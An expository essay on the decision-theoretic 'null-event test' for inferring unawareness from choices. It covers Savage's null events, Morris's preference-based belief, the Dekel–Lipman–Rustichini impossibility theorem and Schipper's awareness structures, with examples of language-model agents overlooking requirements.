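# The null-event test: detecting what an AI agent is unaware of from its choices

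## What is unawareness, and what can choices show about it?

In decision theory and economics, an agent is unaware of a possibility when it does not have that possibility in mind. An agent that is merely uncertain has the possibility in mind but does not know whether it holds. Schipper's (2014) survey of the field, *Unawareness*, compares unawareness with risk and ambiguity, an older distinction due to Frank Knight. Under risk, an agent can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, it has the list but struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. The null-event test is a method for finding what is missing by observing the agent's choices, looking for events on which no bet, for or against, changes what the agent chooses. Economists devised the test for an idealised decision maker, but an AI agent's choices can also be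 observed, so one can ask whether the test would work there too.

*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) gives the standard example, in which a buyer is considering a firm that may later face a costly lawsuit. The sale documents are long, and the seller offers two contracts that differ only in one clause, which makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit under contract 1 and the seller responsible under contract 2. The buyer treats the two contracts as equally good, for which there are at least three possible explanations. The buyer may think a lawsuit is impossible, may think it is possible but not care about the money, or may have missed the clause, so that a lawsuit never came to mind.

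The three buyers look alike on this one choice, but they would react differently to the same remark. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) point out in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* that even an uninformative statement like "it might or might not happen" can change the decision of someone who had not thought of the event. A buyer who has considered a lawsuit and ruled it out learns nothing from that statement. Some omissions are harmless, though. Dekel and colleagues observe that someone choosing a route to work can leave out construction sites, ambulances and places to stop for petrol, as long as their estimate of each route's travel time is good.

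### States, events and acts

Most of the terms needed to state the problem exactly come from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a full description, in a given vocabulary, of how things might be. If the vocabulary covers only the lawsuit, there are two states, one with a lawsuit and one without. If it also covers rain, there are four. An event is something that may or may not obtain, and formally it is the set of states in which it does. The negation of an event E, written ¬E, is the set of states in which E does not obtain.

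An act is an option described by what it yields in each state. Savage's own illustration is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth of unknown quality. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. The buyer's contracts, with Schipper's payoffs, are acts of the same kind:

| Act | Lawsuit (E) | No lawsuit (¬E) |
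|---|---|---|
| Contract 1: the buyer bears the lawsuit | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2: the seller bears the lawsuit | 100 | 100 |

The composite act f_E g yields what f yields in states where the event E occurs, and what g yields in all other states. Let f pay 80 in every state, and let g and h each pay 100 in every state. Contract 1 is f_E g and contract 2 is h_E g. Both contracts yield the same outside E, so any preference the buyer has between them must come from what they yield in E.

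An agent prefers one act to another if it would choose that act when only the two were on offer. It is indifferent if it prefers neither. Indifference is harder to observe than preference, because an agent forced to choose will pick an act even if it is indifferent. Savage suggested attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the acts. If the agent is indifferent, it should choose whichever act carries the bonus. He conceded that this is slightly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

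### From choices to beliefs

Economists call the practice of inferring values and beliefs from choices "revealed preference". On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another. The null-event test works with either definition, provided that any such judgements are reflected in the agent's choices.

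Savage wanted to identify beliefs in the same way. Suppose someone is holding a brown egg and a white one, and an observer wants to know which one the person thinks is more likely to be good. The observer could ask, but Savage preferred to let the person pick an egg and win a dollar if that egg is good. The observer also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that the person has no stake in the eggs besides the dollar. If the person picks the brown egg, the choice shows that they think it is more likely to be good than the white one. The economist Stephen Morris later extended this style of definition from probability to knowledge, and Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, extended it to unawareness.

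The same approach gives a definition of an event that plays no part in an agent's choices. Savage called such an event null. In the notation above, E is null when

f_E g ∼ h_E g for all acts f, g and h,

where ∼ stands for indifference. In words: replace whatever the acts yield on E with anything else, and the agent's ranking never moves. Savage's gloss was that the person considers the event "virtually impossible".

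The formula must hold for all f, g and h, and a buyer who is indifferent between contract 1 and contract 2 has satisfied it for only one choice of them. Perhaps a loss of 20 is too small to bother this buyer, in which case a contract that threatened the loss of the whole firm would break the indifference. Requiring indifference for all possible prizes rules out the explanation that the buyer does not care about the money. The only exception is someone who is indifferent among all prizes, and Savage excluded that person with a separate postulate.

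The remaining explanations, that the buyer thinks a lawsuit impossible or has never thought of one, are much harder to tell apart. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The investment pays 10, unless there is a revolution, in which case it loses 100. The umbrella is worth 5 or 6 and the savings 0 or 8, depending on the rain. An agent who thinks only about rain, and tacitly assumes there will be no revolution, sees a certain 10 and invests. So does an agent who has thought about a revolution and given it probability zero. Savage's definition alone cannot distinguish these two agents, because it applies only to events within the small world of states the agent considers. He held that people can only decide by "artificially confining attention" to such a world, and he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting one.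 The null-event test is meant to distinguish the two agents by also checking the event's negation.

Subjective expected utility is the theory that lies behind these inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes it as the canonical theory of choice, though one that a large body of experiments has challenged since the mid-1960s. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his postulates, then there are a utility function u over consequences and a probability measure μ over states such that the agent ranks f at least as high as g exactly when Σ μ(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ μ(s)u(g(s)), with both sums running over all the states s. For the buyer, the value of contract 2 minus the value of contract 1 comes to

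μ(E) × [u(100) − u(80)].

The term in square brackets is the stake, the difference in utility between the two prizes attached to the event. The product is zero if the buyer assigns the lawsuit zero probability or does not care about the difference between 80 and 100. If the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, Schipper's theory leaves μ(E) undefined, and the buyer values both contracts at 100, which is what the firm seems to be worth.

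All of this makes the strong assumption that the agent has a stable utility over acts, meaning one fixed scale of value that accounts for its choices across menus, wordings and occasions. Savage identified an act with its consequences, so two descriptions of the same consequences are one act, and an agent that ranks them differently has no ranking of acts in his sense. A buyer who always takes the first contract on the page chooses consistently by position, but those choices carry no information about how the buyer regards lawsuits. Stability does not require preferences to survive every discovery. Schipper gives the decision maker a separate preference relation for each level of awareness, so a lover of onions may rank them lower on hearing that an expert suspects them of causing a fatal disease. He does require choices at any one level to conform to expected utility. His results assume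 this, and he writes that it would be more desirable to establish from the choices both that the agent maximises expected utility and that it is unaware of a given event. Whether language models choose in this way is an empirical question, and much of the test's value for AI depends on the answer.

### Lacking the concept and failing to bring it to mind

People use "unaware" for two conditions. In one, the agent lacks the concept. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, imagines Iggy, a member of an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. Iggy doesn't believe, doubt or suspend judgement on the claim that the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as Cape York, because he cannot form the thought. In the other condition, the agent has the concept but fails to bring it to mind when it matters, as when a buyer knows what a lawsuit is but doesn't think of the possibility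 of one when deciding whether to buy.

Economists generally say that they are modelling the lack of a concept. Schipper's handbook chapter *Awareness* (2014) contrasts not knowing that an event obtained with being unable to conceive of it. But the literature is inconsistent. The same chapter explains "aware" as "being present in mind" and "paying attention to", and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses both "present to mind" and "lack of conception" to describe one thing. Dekel and colleagues say that an unforeseen contingency need not be inconceivable, and that the parties to a contract could typically include the contingencies they miss if they took enough time. Elliott finds four senses of awareness in use: being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it consciously, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time.

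For the purposes of decision-making, it may not be necessary to choose between defining unawareness as lacking a concept and defining it as failing to think of something. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if and only if the agent could take it into account in the current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, the Icelanders who built a hydropower plant in 1904 with no thought of its climate benefits were unaware of those benefits, and someone who forgets about health when comparing careers is unaware of health. Steele and Stefánsson add that the line between missing concepts and absent-mindedness is far from sharp. A test that relies on choices could not distinguish the two anyway, because a possibility that plays no part in a decision does not affect the choices, whatever the reason for its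 absence.

The difference still matters for the theory because, as Elliott notes, many of the standard formal conditions on awareness fit the ability to entertain a thought better than they fit attention. One such condition is that an agent is aware of a complex proposition exactly when it is aware of every simple proposition in it. Schipper himself has doubts about this condition, and suggests that sometimes being unable to "connect various thoughts" may be a feature of unawareness.

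A language model trained on a vast range of text has met almost any concept, apart from those newer than the text or private to some organisation. If it overlooks a possibility, it has most likely failed to connect that possibility with the decision. The best-known case is a question that spread across social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash one's car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. One of the replies in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) considered when driving would make sense, but the only reason it gave was difficulty in walking. It is hard to believe that any of these models lacked the concept of a car wash.

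Li, Zhang and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models and recorded how strongly each favoured walking. The preference for walking fell with distance along a curve of much the same shape as for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. The need to bring the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the seven models the shift was too small to change the answer at short distances. So the car still had some effect on the computation, although some of the shift may be due to the mere mention of a car. This partial effect fits poorly with the economists' view that awareness has no degrees.

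In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish prompts in which a hidden requirement applies from versions in which it does not. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B. That alone proves little, since a probe can pick up differences that the model never uses. A comparison of GPT-OSS-20B's answers is more persuasive. The model scored about 25 percentage points higher with an added sentence that stated the requirement than with a neutral sentence of similar length, so it could use the requirement once the prompt stated it.

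### Why an evaluator would look at behaviour

A language-model agent is a trained policy, a rule produced by machine learning that maps inputs to actions. Nobody wrote a list of states or a table of probabilities into it, so an evaluator has to find out what it takes into account. For example, an agent may be about to delete a directory to free space. If it wrongly believes that a backup must exist, evidence may correct it. If it gives no weight to losing the files, the problem is its values. If it never considered whether there was a backup, a reminder might be enough.

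Asking the agent which of these is true has a problem in principle. An agent may suspect that it has overlooked something, but in the standard models it never knows that it is unaware of a specific event, because knowing this would require having the event in mind. An open question ("what have you left out?") therefore cannot reveal what the agent was unaware of when it decided, and a specific question ("have you thought about backups?") makes the agent think of the event. Language models also pose a practical problem. A model may state a requirement correctly when asked about it and still ignore it in the next decision, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model will choose well.

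A correct choice does not prove that a model noticed the relevant fact. A model that says "drive" may have noticed that the car must be at the car wash, or it may favour driving as the cautious answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues distinguished these explanations by changing one fact in each scenario so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, they changed the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in every trial where the requirement applied and in 18% of trials where it did not. The null-event test similarly varies what depends on an event and checks whether the decision changes.

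Savage's objection to direct questioning was more general. He argued that if a state of mind shows up only in what a person says under interrogation, it has no bearing on how that person acts under uncertainty. He did allow a halfway method, describing a situation and asking what the person would do in it, which he considered a compromise between economy and rigour when the aim is to predict behaviour. Much testing of language models uses this method. The model reads about a choice and names an option, but no one carries it out.

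## How did Morris define knowledge by preferences, and why does it leave no room for unawareness?

Savage used choices to find out how probable a person thinks an event is. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, used choices to study the logic of belief, specifically whether an agent's beliefs are true and whether the agent has correct beliefs about its own beliefs.

An agent's beliefs can differ from state to state, so Morris gives the agent a separate preference relation at each state. A state must then describe the agent's mind as well as the lawsuit and the weather, so "the buyer believes there will be no lawsuit" is an event. The notation f ∼_ω g means that the agent is indifferent between acts f and g at state ω, and f ≻_ω g means that it strictly prefers f there. At every state the agent can rank any two acts, its rankings are transitive, and the number of states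 is finite.

At state ω the agent has a Savage belief in E when ¬E is null there:

f_¬E g ∼_ω h_¬E g for all acts f, g and h.

A buyer who believes in this sense that nobody will sue would not give up a cent for protection against a lawsuit.

A second definition starts from single states. A state ω′ matters at ω if f_{ω′} g ≻_ω h_{ω′} g for some acts f, g and h. The two acts being compared differ only in what they yield in ω′, so changing the payoff in that one state is enough to make the agent prefer one act to the other. The set of all states that matter at ω, P(ω), is the set of states the agent considers possible at ω.

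The two definitions agree, in that the agent believes E at ω exactly when P(ω) lies inside E. If ¬E is null, the agent is indifferent between acts that differ in only one state of ¬E, so no state of ¬E matters. Conversely, if no state of ¬E matters, one can turn f_¬E g into h_¬E g by changing the payoffs one state at a time. Each change leaves the agent indifferent, so by transitivity the agent is indifferent between the first act and the last, and ¬E is null. This argument works only if the chain of changes ends. Schipper could not prove his own version for infinitely many states without further assumptions, and he suspects that this is one reason Morris assumed a finite number.

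### From the logic of belief to conditions on preferences

Each familiar property of belief now corresponds to a condition on which states matter where.

| Property | What it requires of belief | Condition on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | If the agent believes E, then E obtains | Every state matters at itself |
| Positive introspection | If the agent believes E, it believes that it believes E | If ω′ matters at ω, and ω″ matters at ω′, then ω″ matters at ω |
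| Negative introspection | If the agent does not believe E, it believes that it does not believe E | If ω′ and ω″ both matter at ω, then ω″ matters at ω′ |

Positive introspection is an example of such a match. Suppose the condition on preferences holds and the agent believes E at ω, so that P(ω) lies inside E. Let ω′ be any state in P(ω). By the condition, every state that matters at ω′ also matters at ω and so lies in E. The agent therefore believes E at ω′ too. Since this holds for every state the agent considers possible at ω, the agent believes at ω that it believes E.

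For the converse, suppose the condition fails. Then there are states ω, ω′ and ω″ such that ω′ matters at ω and ω″ matters at ω′, but ω″ does not matter at ω. Let E be the event that contains every state except ω″. The agent believes E at ω, because ω″ does not matter there. It does not believe E at ω′, because ω″ does matter there. Since ω′ matters at ω, the agent does not believe at ω that it believes E, even though it does believe E there.

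The truth condition separates knowledge from belief. A buyer may have ruled out a lawsuit on the day someone files one. Payoffs that depend on a lawsuit then do not matter to the buyer, and the buyer's Savage belief that nobody will sue is false. Schipper imposes a version of the truth condition and so speaks of knowledge. He also concedes that testing the introspection conditions would require bets on what someone believes, and that it is unclear how to word such bets in practice.

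### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

For an agent that maximises expected utility, a Savage belief in E is a belief with probability one. In *Alternative Notions of Knowledge*, Morris (1994) considers other agents, such as one with lexicographic beliefs, which has a ranked list of probability measures and uses a later one only to break a tie. Suppose that its first measure gives a tossed coin no chance of landing on its edge, while its second gives the edge some chance. When two bets are equally good on the first measure, the agent takes the one that pays more if the coin lands on its edge. The edge is therefore not null, and the agent has no Savage belief that the coin will land heads or tails. Yet it prefers any bet that pays more on both heads and tails, whatever the bets pay on the edge. Morris calls this pattern strong belief, although it is easier to satisfy than Savage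 belief.

In *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences*, Asheim (2000) extends the approach to agents that cannot rank every pair of acts. Strong belief also applies to such agents, but if there is a best or a worst possible prize, an agent may strongly believe E and strongly believe F without strongly believing that both obtain. Asheim's definition avoids this problem. An agent believes E if E contains some non-empty set of states such that the agent prefers one act to another whenever the first gives at least as good a prize in every state of that set and a better prize in at least one. If the agent can rank all acts, this definition coincides with strong belief, and both amount to belief with probability one.

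Asheim also assumes that at every state the agent strictly prefers some act to another. This assumption guarantees that some state matters to the agent's preferences, and it conflicts with the attempt to fit unawareness into Morris's framework.

### The collapse in a single state space

An agent that has never thought of a lawsuit should ignore stakes on both a lawsuit and its absence. In Morris's framework, that would make both E (a lawsuit) and ¬E (no lawsuit) null. Any two acts f and h can be combined into the composite act h_E f.

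1. The acts f and h_E f differ only on E. Since E is null, f ∼ h_E f.
2. The acts h_E f and h differ only on ¬E. Since ¬E is null, h_E f ∼ h.
3. By transitivity, f ∼ h.

For example, let f pay 100 in every state and h pay nothing in any state. The composite act pays nothing if there is a lawsuit and 100 otherwise. The buyer would be indifferent between f and the composite act, and between the composite act and h, and hence between 100 and nothing. The same reasoning applies to every pair of acts, so a buyer unaware of one clause in a contract would be indifferent between any two acts.

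If both events are null, the buyer has a Savage belief both that there will be a lawsuit and that there will not, and considers no state possible. An expected-utility maximiser would have to give both E and ¬E probability zero, although the two probabilities must add up to one.

The derivation uses only transitivity and the fact that every state lies either in E or in ¬E. As the next section explains, Schipper avoids its conclusion by adding states that lie in neither, because they are described in a vocabulary that cannot express E.

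Without such states, a buyer who overlooks the lawsuit but still cares about money can only be represented as believing there will be no lawsuit. The investor who tacitly assumes there will be no revolution in Haiti is a similar case, and illustrates a proposal by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon. Dekel and colleagues note in their survey of unforeseen contingencies that this proposal is in some settings equivalent to ordinary expected utility with zero probability on the unforeseen states, though the equivalence can fail, for instance when bankruptcy carries large penalties.

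### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists ran into a similar obstacle in models of knowledge that leave preferences out. These models start from the set P(ω) of states the agent considers possible at ω, and the agent knows E at ω when P(ω) lies inside E. Several economists hoped to represent unawareness by dropping negative introspection, the assumption that an agent who doesn't know E knows that he doesn't know it. This assumption fails for someone who has never thought of E.

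In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) illustrate the idea by adapting the economist John Geanakoplos's story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. In state a a human intruder comes and the dog barks, in state b a canine intruder comes and the cat howls, and in state c nobody comes and both animals stay quiet. Watson can tell which state he is in when he hears a bark or a howl, so P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {b}. He learns nothing from silence, because he does not think of what the animals would have done, so P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c Watson does not know the event {a}, that a human intruder came. He also fails to know {a} at b, so his not knowing it is the event {b, c}, and at c he does not know that event either. Negative introspection therefore fails at c, and Watson seems to be unaware of {a}.

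Morris's definitions make the example look less convincing. State a belongs to P(c), so payoffs in state a matter to Watson at c, and he would prefer a policy that insures him against a human intruder to one that does not. Someone unaware of intruders would see no difference between the policies. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues raise a similar worry about a scientist who has never thought of a disintegrating ozone layer. They ask how she can consider a state possible "and yet not recognize its meaning".

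Dekel and colleagues go further and prove that no model of this kind can succeed. They let U(E) be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E and make three assumptions about U(E).

- Plausibility: an agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E.
- AU introspection: an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

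They intend plausibility to apply to failures to foresee something, not failures to understand it. A doctor working fifty years before they wrote did not foresee AIDS, but if asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

Suppose that a buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, E. By AU introspection, the buyer is unaware of the event U(E), the event of being unaware of the lawsuit. Plausibility applies to that event as well, so the buyer does not know that he does not know U(E). But by KU introspection he knows U(E) in no state whatever, which makes "the buyer does not know U(E)" true in every state. It is therefore the same event as Ω, the set of all states. So the buyer does not know Ω. In symbols, with K(E) for the set of states at which the agent knows E:

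U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω).

Necessitation is the property that the agent always knows Ω. If it holds, ¬K(Ω) is empty and the agent is never unaware of anything. If we assume only that knowledge is monotonic, an agent that knows an event also knows every event it entails. Every event entails Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. This total ignorance is the counterpart of the collapse of preferences into total indifference.

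Morris's Savage beliefs satisfy both properties automatically. The negation of Ω is the empty set, and changing payoffs in no state leaves any agent indifferent, so every agent believes Ω. If an event contains P(ω), every larger event does too, and an agent who believes the smaller event therefore believes the larger one. So changing the introspection conditions in the table above would not make room for unawareness that meets the three axioms.

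One might define knowledge so that it has neither property. Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example in which an agent is unaware of some events, knows others, and satisfies all three axioms. They reject it because it violates weak necessitation, their requirement that an agent aware of a proposition know obvious tautologies about it, such as that the proposition implies itself. In a standard model every tautology is true in all states, so each corresponds to the event Ω. Under weak necessitation, an agent that does not know Ω is therefore aware of nothing, and the three axioms again allow only an agent that is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

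"Standard" here refers to two assumptions. First, every proposition is true or false in every state, and the obvious tautologies are always true. Second, if two propositions are true in the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. The theorem does not rule out models that drop one of these assumptions. Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If the agent has not thought of lawsuits, its own states should leave open whether there is one. They sketch such a model and remark that its value depends on whether it can support a useful decision theory, which Schipper later tried to supply in work on choices.

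### Keeping the standard state space

The theorem became the standard view, but it has critics. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the knowledge of an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model. Rathke also proposes a revised version of that model. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep necessitation and question whether the three axioms should hold at every state.

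Some states in a model represent situations that the analyst wants to make predictions about, while others are there only to represent what the agent fails to know. For example, to model rational people who doubt one another's rationality, an analyst must include states in which those people are irrational, without predicting that they ever will be. Fritz and Lederman argue that models of unawareness need the same distinction. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent that is unaware of E does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. Analysts usually represent this by including a state at which the agent does know that it is unaware of E. KU introspection fails at that state, but the analyst is not trying to make predictions about it.

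One of their models has four states, and only state 1 is real. At state 1 the agent considers all four possible, but the only distinction it is aware of is between state 1 and the rest. At each of the other states it knows which state it is in and is also aware of the distinction between that state and the remaining two. The agent is therefore unaware of the event {3} at states 1, 2 and 4, but not at state 3. The event of being unaware of {3} is {1, 2, 4}, which the agent at state 1 neither knows nor is aware of. All three axioms hold at state 1, and necessitation holds at every state. The original theorem does not apply because at state 2 the agent knows that it is unaware of {3}.

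This solution has a drawback, which Fritz and Lederman show with a theorem of their own. Suppose that an agent aware of an event's negation is aware of the event, and that an agent aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. Let the agent be aware of an event E. Since E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", the agent is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty set, so the agent is also aware of the empty set. The empty set is the same as "the empty set and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of F. An agent aware of any event is therefore aware of every event, and this result needs the two assumptions only at the real state.

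They give up the assumption that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of its conjuncts. Suppose a detective is thinking about whether a dog barked but not about whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. The event that the dog barked is the same set of states as the event that the dog barked and that, if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked. Under the assumption, the detective would therefore have to be attending to Holmes's pipe. The assumption is much more reasonable for sentences, since someone who can process a long sentence can usually process its parts. They also doubt plausibility itself when "aware" means "attending", because most people know that there are more than four stars without thinking about it.

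A test based on choices in a single state space still fails, because the collapse of preferences required no axioms about awareness, so relaxing those axioms at unreal states cannot prevent it. In the decision theory that Fritz and Lederman outline, an agent has probabilities for all events, but the probabilities it uses are defined only for the events it attends to. They say explicitly that they do not try to infer awareness from choices. Their models show that standard states can represent unawareness, but an event and its negation still cannot both be null for an agent that cares about anything.

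### Awareness without a definition in terms of knowledge

Wesley Holliday's model, in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, departs from an older tradition that defines unawareness through knowledge. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini define an agent as unaware of E exactly when it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E. Holliday objects with the case of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when the firm is fraudulently hiding its losses. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. He is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability under this definition, even though he has it in mind.

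Holliday therefore specifies awareness separately. His model replaces complete states with partial possibilities, some of which refine others. In his version of the Watson story, one possibility leaves open whether the dog barks, and it has two refinements, one where the dog barks and one where it doesn't. Watson is aware of all three possibilities if the dog barks, but only of the unsettled one if it stays quiet. An agent is aware of an event when it can divide every possibility it is aware of into the part where the event holds and the part where it doesn't. Watson can't do this when the dog is quiet, so he is unaware of barking and, for the same reason, of his own unawareness.

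The model avoids the theorem by weakening plausibility. If an agent never knows that it is unaware of barking, then the event that it doesn't know this holds in every possibility, which makes it the trivial event Ω. Holliday accepts that Watson can know the trivial event, because he can do so without understanding every sentence that expresses it, and he might not have a sentence about barking in mind. Like Fritz and Lederman, Holliday also denies that an agent who is aware of a conjunction of events must be aware of each conjunct.

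Morris's approach handles the overconfident investor more easily than the definition through knowledge does. The stakes on the firm being profitable affect his choices, but the stakes on its being unprofitable do not. Only one of the two events is null, so his choices reveal a false belief rather than a gap in awareness.

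## How does the null-event test work?

In a single state space, every state lies in either an event or its negation, so the two cannot both be null unless the agent is indifferent to everything. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper remove this restriction by adding states that lie in neither. Economists usually call their model an unawareness structure. Heifetz and colleagues also call it an awareness structure, a name that elsewhere refers to a different model by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. Schipper later added preferences to unawareness structures and proved that, under certain conditions, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when the event and its negation are both null.

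### The smallest awareness structure

An awareness structure, as Heifetz and colleagues define it, contains several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. The example of the buyer and the lawsuit needs only two. The rich space has two states: L, where there is a lawsuit, and N, where there is none. The poor space has one state, B (for "blank"), whose description doesn't mention lawsuits. B is how both L and N look to a buyer who does not have lawsuits in mind, rather than a third thing that could happen to the firm.

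A projection maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one and drops the details that can't be described in the poorer space's vocabulary. Here it maps both L and N to B. Every poor state must be the projection of at least one rich state. In structures with more spaces, dropping details in two steps must give the same result as dropping them all at once. Schipper relates these maps to Savage's remark that one state of a small world corresponds to a set of states of a larger one.

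An event consists of a set of states in one space, its base space, and every state in a richer space that projects into that set, since a richer vocabulary can describe the same fact. Its negation consists of the remaining states in the base space and every state in a richer space that projects to one of them. If E is the event of a lawsuit, then E is {L}, ¬E is {N}, and B belongs to neither. The negation of E therefore differs from its set complement, {N, B}. That complement is not an event, because an event that contains B must also contain every state that projects to B, including L.

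Heifetz and colleagues also work through a case with three facts, p, q and r, which gives eight spaces and 27 states. The event that r is true contains nine states, and its negation contains another nine. In the other nine, r has no truth value.

An event and its negation have the same base space, so an agent that is aware of one is also aware of the other. Heifetz and colleagues therefore describe awareness in their model as awareness of questions or issues, such as whether there will be a lawsuit.

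The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini no longer rules out unawareness. Their proof treated "the buyer does not know that he is unaware of a lawsuit" as the same event as Ω, because it holds in every state. In the awareness structure, this event is only {L, N}, because B's vocabulary cannot express it. The proof therefore shows only that an unaware buyer does not know {L, N}, the event that there either will or will not be a lawsuit. The buyer still knows Ω, and in a larger structure may know much else.

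In larger structures, two spaces can differ without either being richer than the other. Heifetz and colleagues describe a firm whose status quo value is 100. A lawsuit would reduce its value by 10, and an innovation would raise it by 10. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, and a potential buyer only of the possible innovation. At a price of 100, the buyer expects to get a firm worth 100 or 110, while the owner expects to give up one worth 90 or 100. Both strictly prefer to trade, and each believes the other values the firm at 100.

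This could not happen in a standard model in which people never know anything false. Suppose both sides are willing to trade at some price, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on. In such a model, the firm must then be worth exactly that price, so neither side can strictly prefer to trade.

### Acts with a payoff in every space

Schipper defines an act on the states of all the spaces together, so a contract has one payoff in L, another in N and a third in B. The payoff in B is what the contract seems to yield to a buyer who is unaware of lawsuits. So an act is a label, such as "sign contract 1", that buyers interpret differently depending on what they are aware of.

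The composite act f_E g yields what g yields everywhere outside E, which now includes B. In a single state space, f_E g and g_¬E f are the same act. Here they differ in B, where f_E g yields what g yields and g_¬E f yields what f yields.

This difference prevents the collapse described in the previous section. There, replacing an act f's payoffs first on E and then on ¬E turned f into any other act h. In the awareness structure, the act that results from both replacements has h's payoffs in L and N but keeps f's payoff in B. A buyer can therefore be indifferent to both replacements and still prefer f to h.

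The most important condition on preferences, which Schipper calls confined extensionality, is that the agent cares only about payoffs at its own awareness level, the space in which it reasons. If two acts have equal payoffs in each state of that space, the agent is indifferent between them, even if their payoffs differ elsewhere.

- An unaware buyer reasons in {B} and ignores the payoffs in L and N, having no thought of either state.
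- An aware buyer reasons in {L, N} and ignores the payoff in B, because L and N already describe everything that B does.

The condition is trivial in a single state space, because two acts that agree in every state are the same act. But it is a substantial assumption in an awareness structure, where it rules out buyers who start thinking about lawsuits when they read a contract that mentions one.

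### Schipper's definitions and theorem

In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper keeps Morris's setting, in which the agent has a preference relation at each of finitely many states, and takes the payoffs to be sums of money. A state matters at ω if changing the payoff in that state can affect the agent's ranking at ω. The states that matter can now come from any of the spaces.

Schipper then defines knowledge, awareness and unawareness by which events are null at ω:

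- The agent knows E if ¬E is null and E is not.
- The agent is aware of E if at least one of E and ¬E is not null.
- The agent is unaware of E if both are null.

Morris could define belief by the nullity of ¬E alone. Schipper has to add that E is not null, since otherwise an unaware agent would count as knowing both E and ¬E. The four possible patterns are:

| Stakes on E affect choices | Stakes on ¬E affect choices | What this shows |
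|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent is aware of E and uncertain about it |
| Yes | No | The agent is certain that E obtains |
| No | Yes | The agent is certain that E does not obtain |
| No | No | The agent is unaware of E |

Heifetz and colleagues had defined knowledge and awareness without mentioning choice. In their model, the agent knows E at ω when every state it considers possible lies in E. It is aware of E when every state it considers possible lies in E or ¬E, and otherwise it is unaware of E. Schipper proved that these definitions agree with the choice-based ones if preferences satisfy seven conditions, which fall into four groups.

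| Group | Condition on preferences |
|---|---|
| Confinement (two conditions) | All the states that matter lie in one space, which is no richer than the space of the actual state |
| Truth (one condition) | The actual state, or its projection to some poorer space, matters |
| Introspection (two conditions) | The same states matter at every state that the agent considers possible |
| Coherence between spaces (two conditions) | At the projection of a state to a poorer space, the agent gains no knowledge or awareness, and keeps what the poorer vocabulary can describe |

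The proof for unawareness starts with a state ω whose vocabulary covers E. The truth condition implies that at least one state matters at ω, and confinement implies that all the states that matter lie in one space, S.

1. Suppose that the vocabulary of S covers E. Every state in S then lies in E or in ¬E, so some state in E or in ¬E matters. There are two acts that differ only in that state and that the agent does not rank equally. Those acts differ only on E, or only on ¬E, so at least one of the two events is not null.
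2. Suppose that the vocabulary of S does not cover E. Then S contains no state of E or of ¬E, so no state in either event matters. One can change the payoffs on E one state at a time, and the agent remains indifferent at each step. By transitivity, E is null, and the same argument shows that ¬E is null.

The proof for knowledge is similar. If ¬E is null and E is not, then some state in E matters and no state in ¬E does. By confinement, all the states that matter lie in the same space, and every state in that space belongs to E or ¬E. So all the states that matter lie in E, and the agent knows E.

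The proof for unawareness uses only transitivity, confinement and part of the truth condition, the requirement that something matters to the agent. The test can therefore also detect unawareness in an agent that has false beliefs. The other conditions ensure that knowledge and awareness have the properties that Heifetz and colleagues require, such as introspection.

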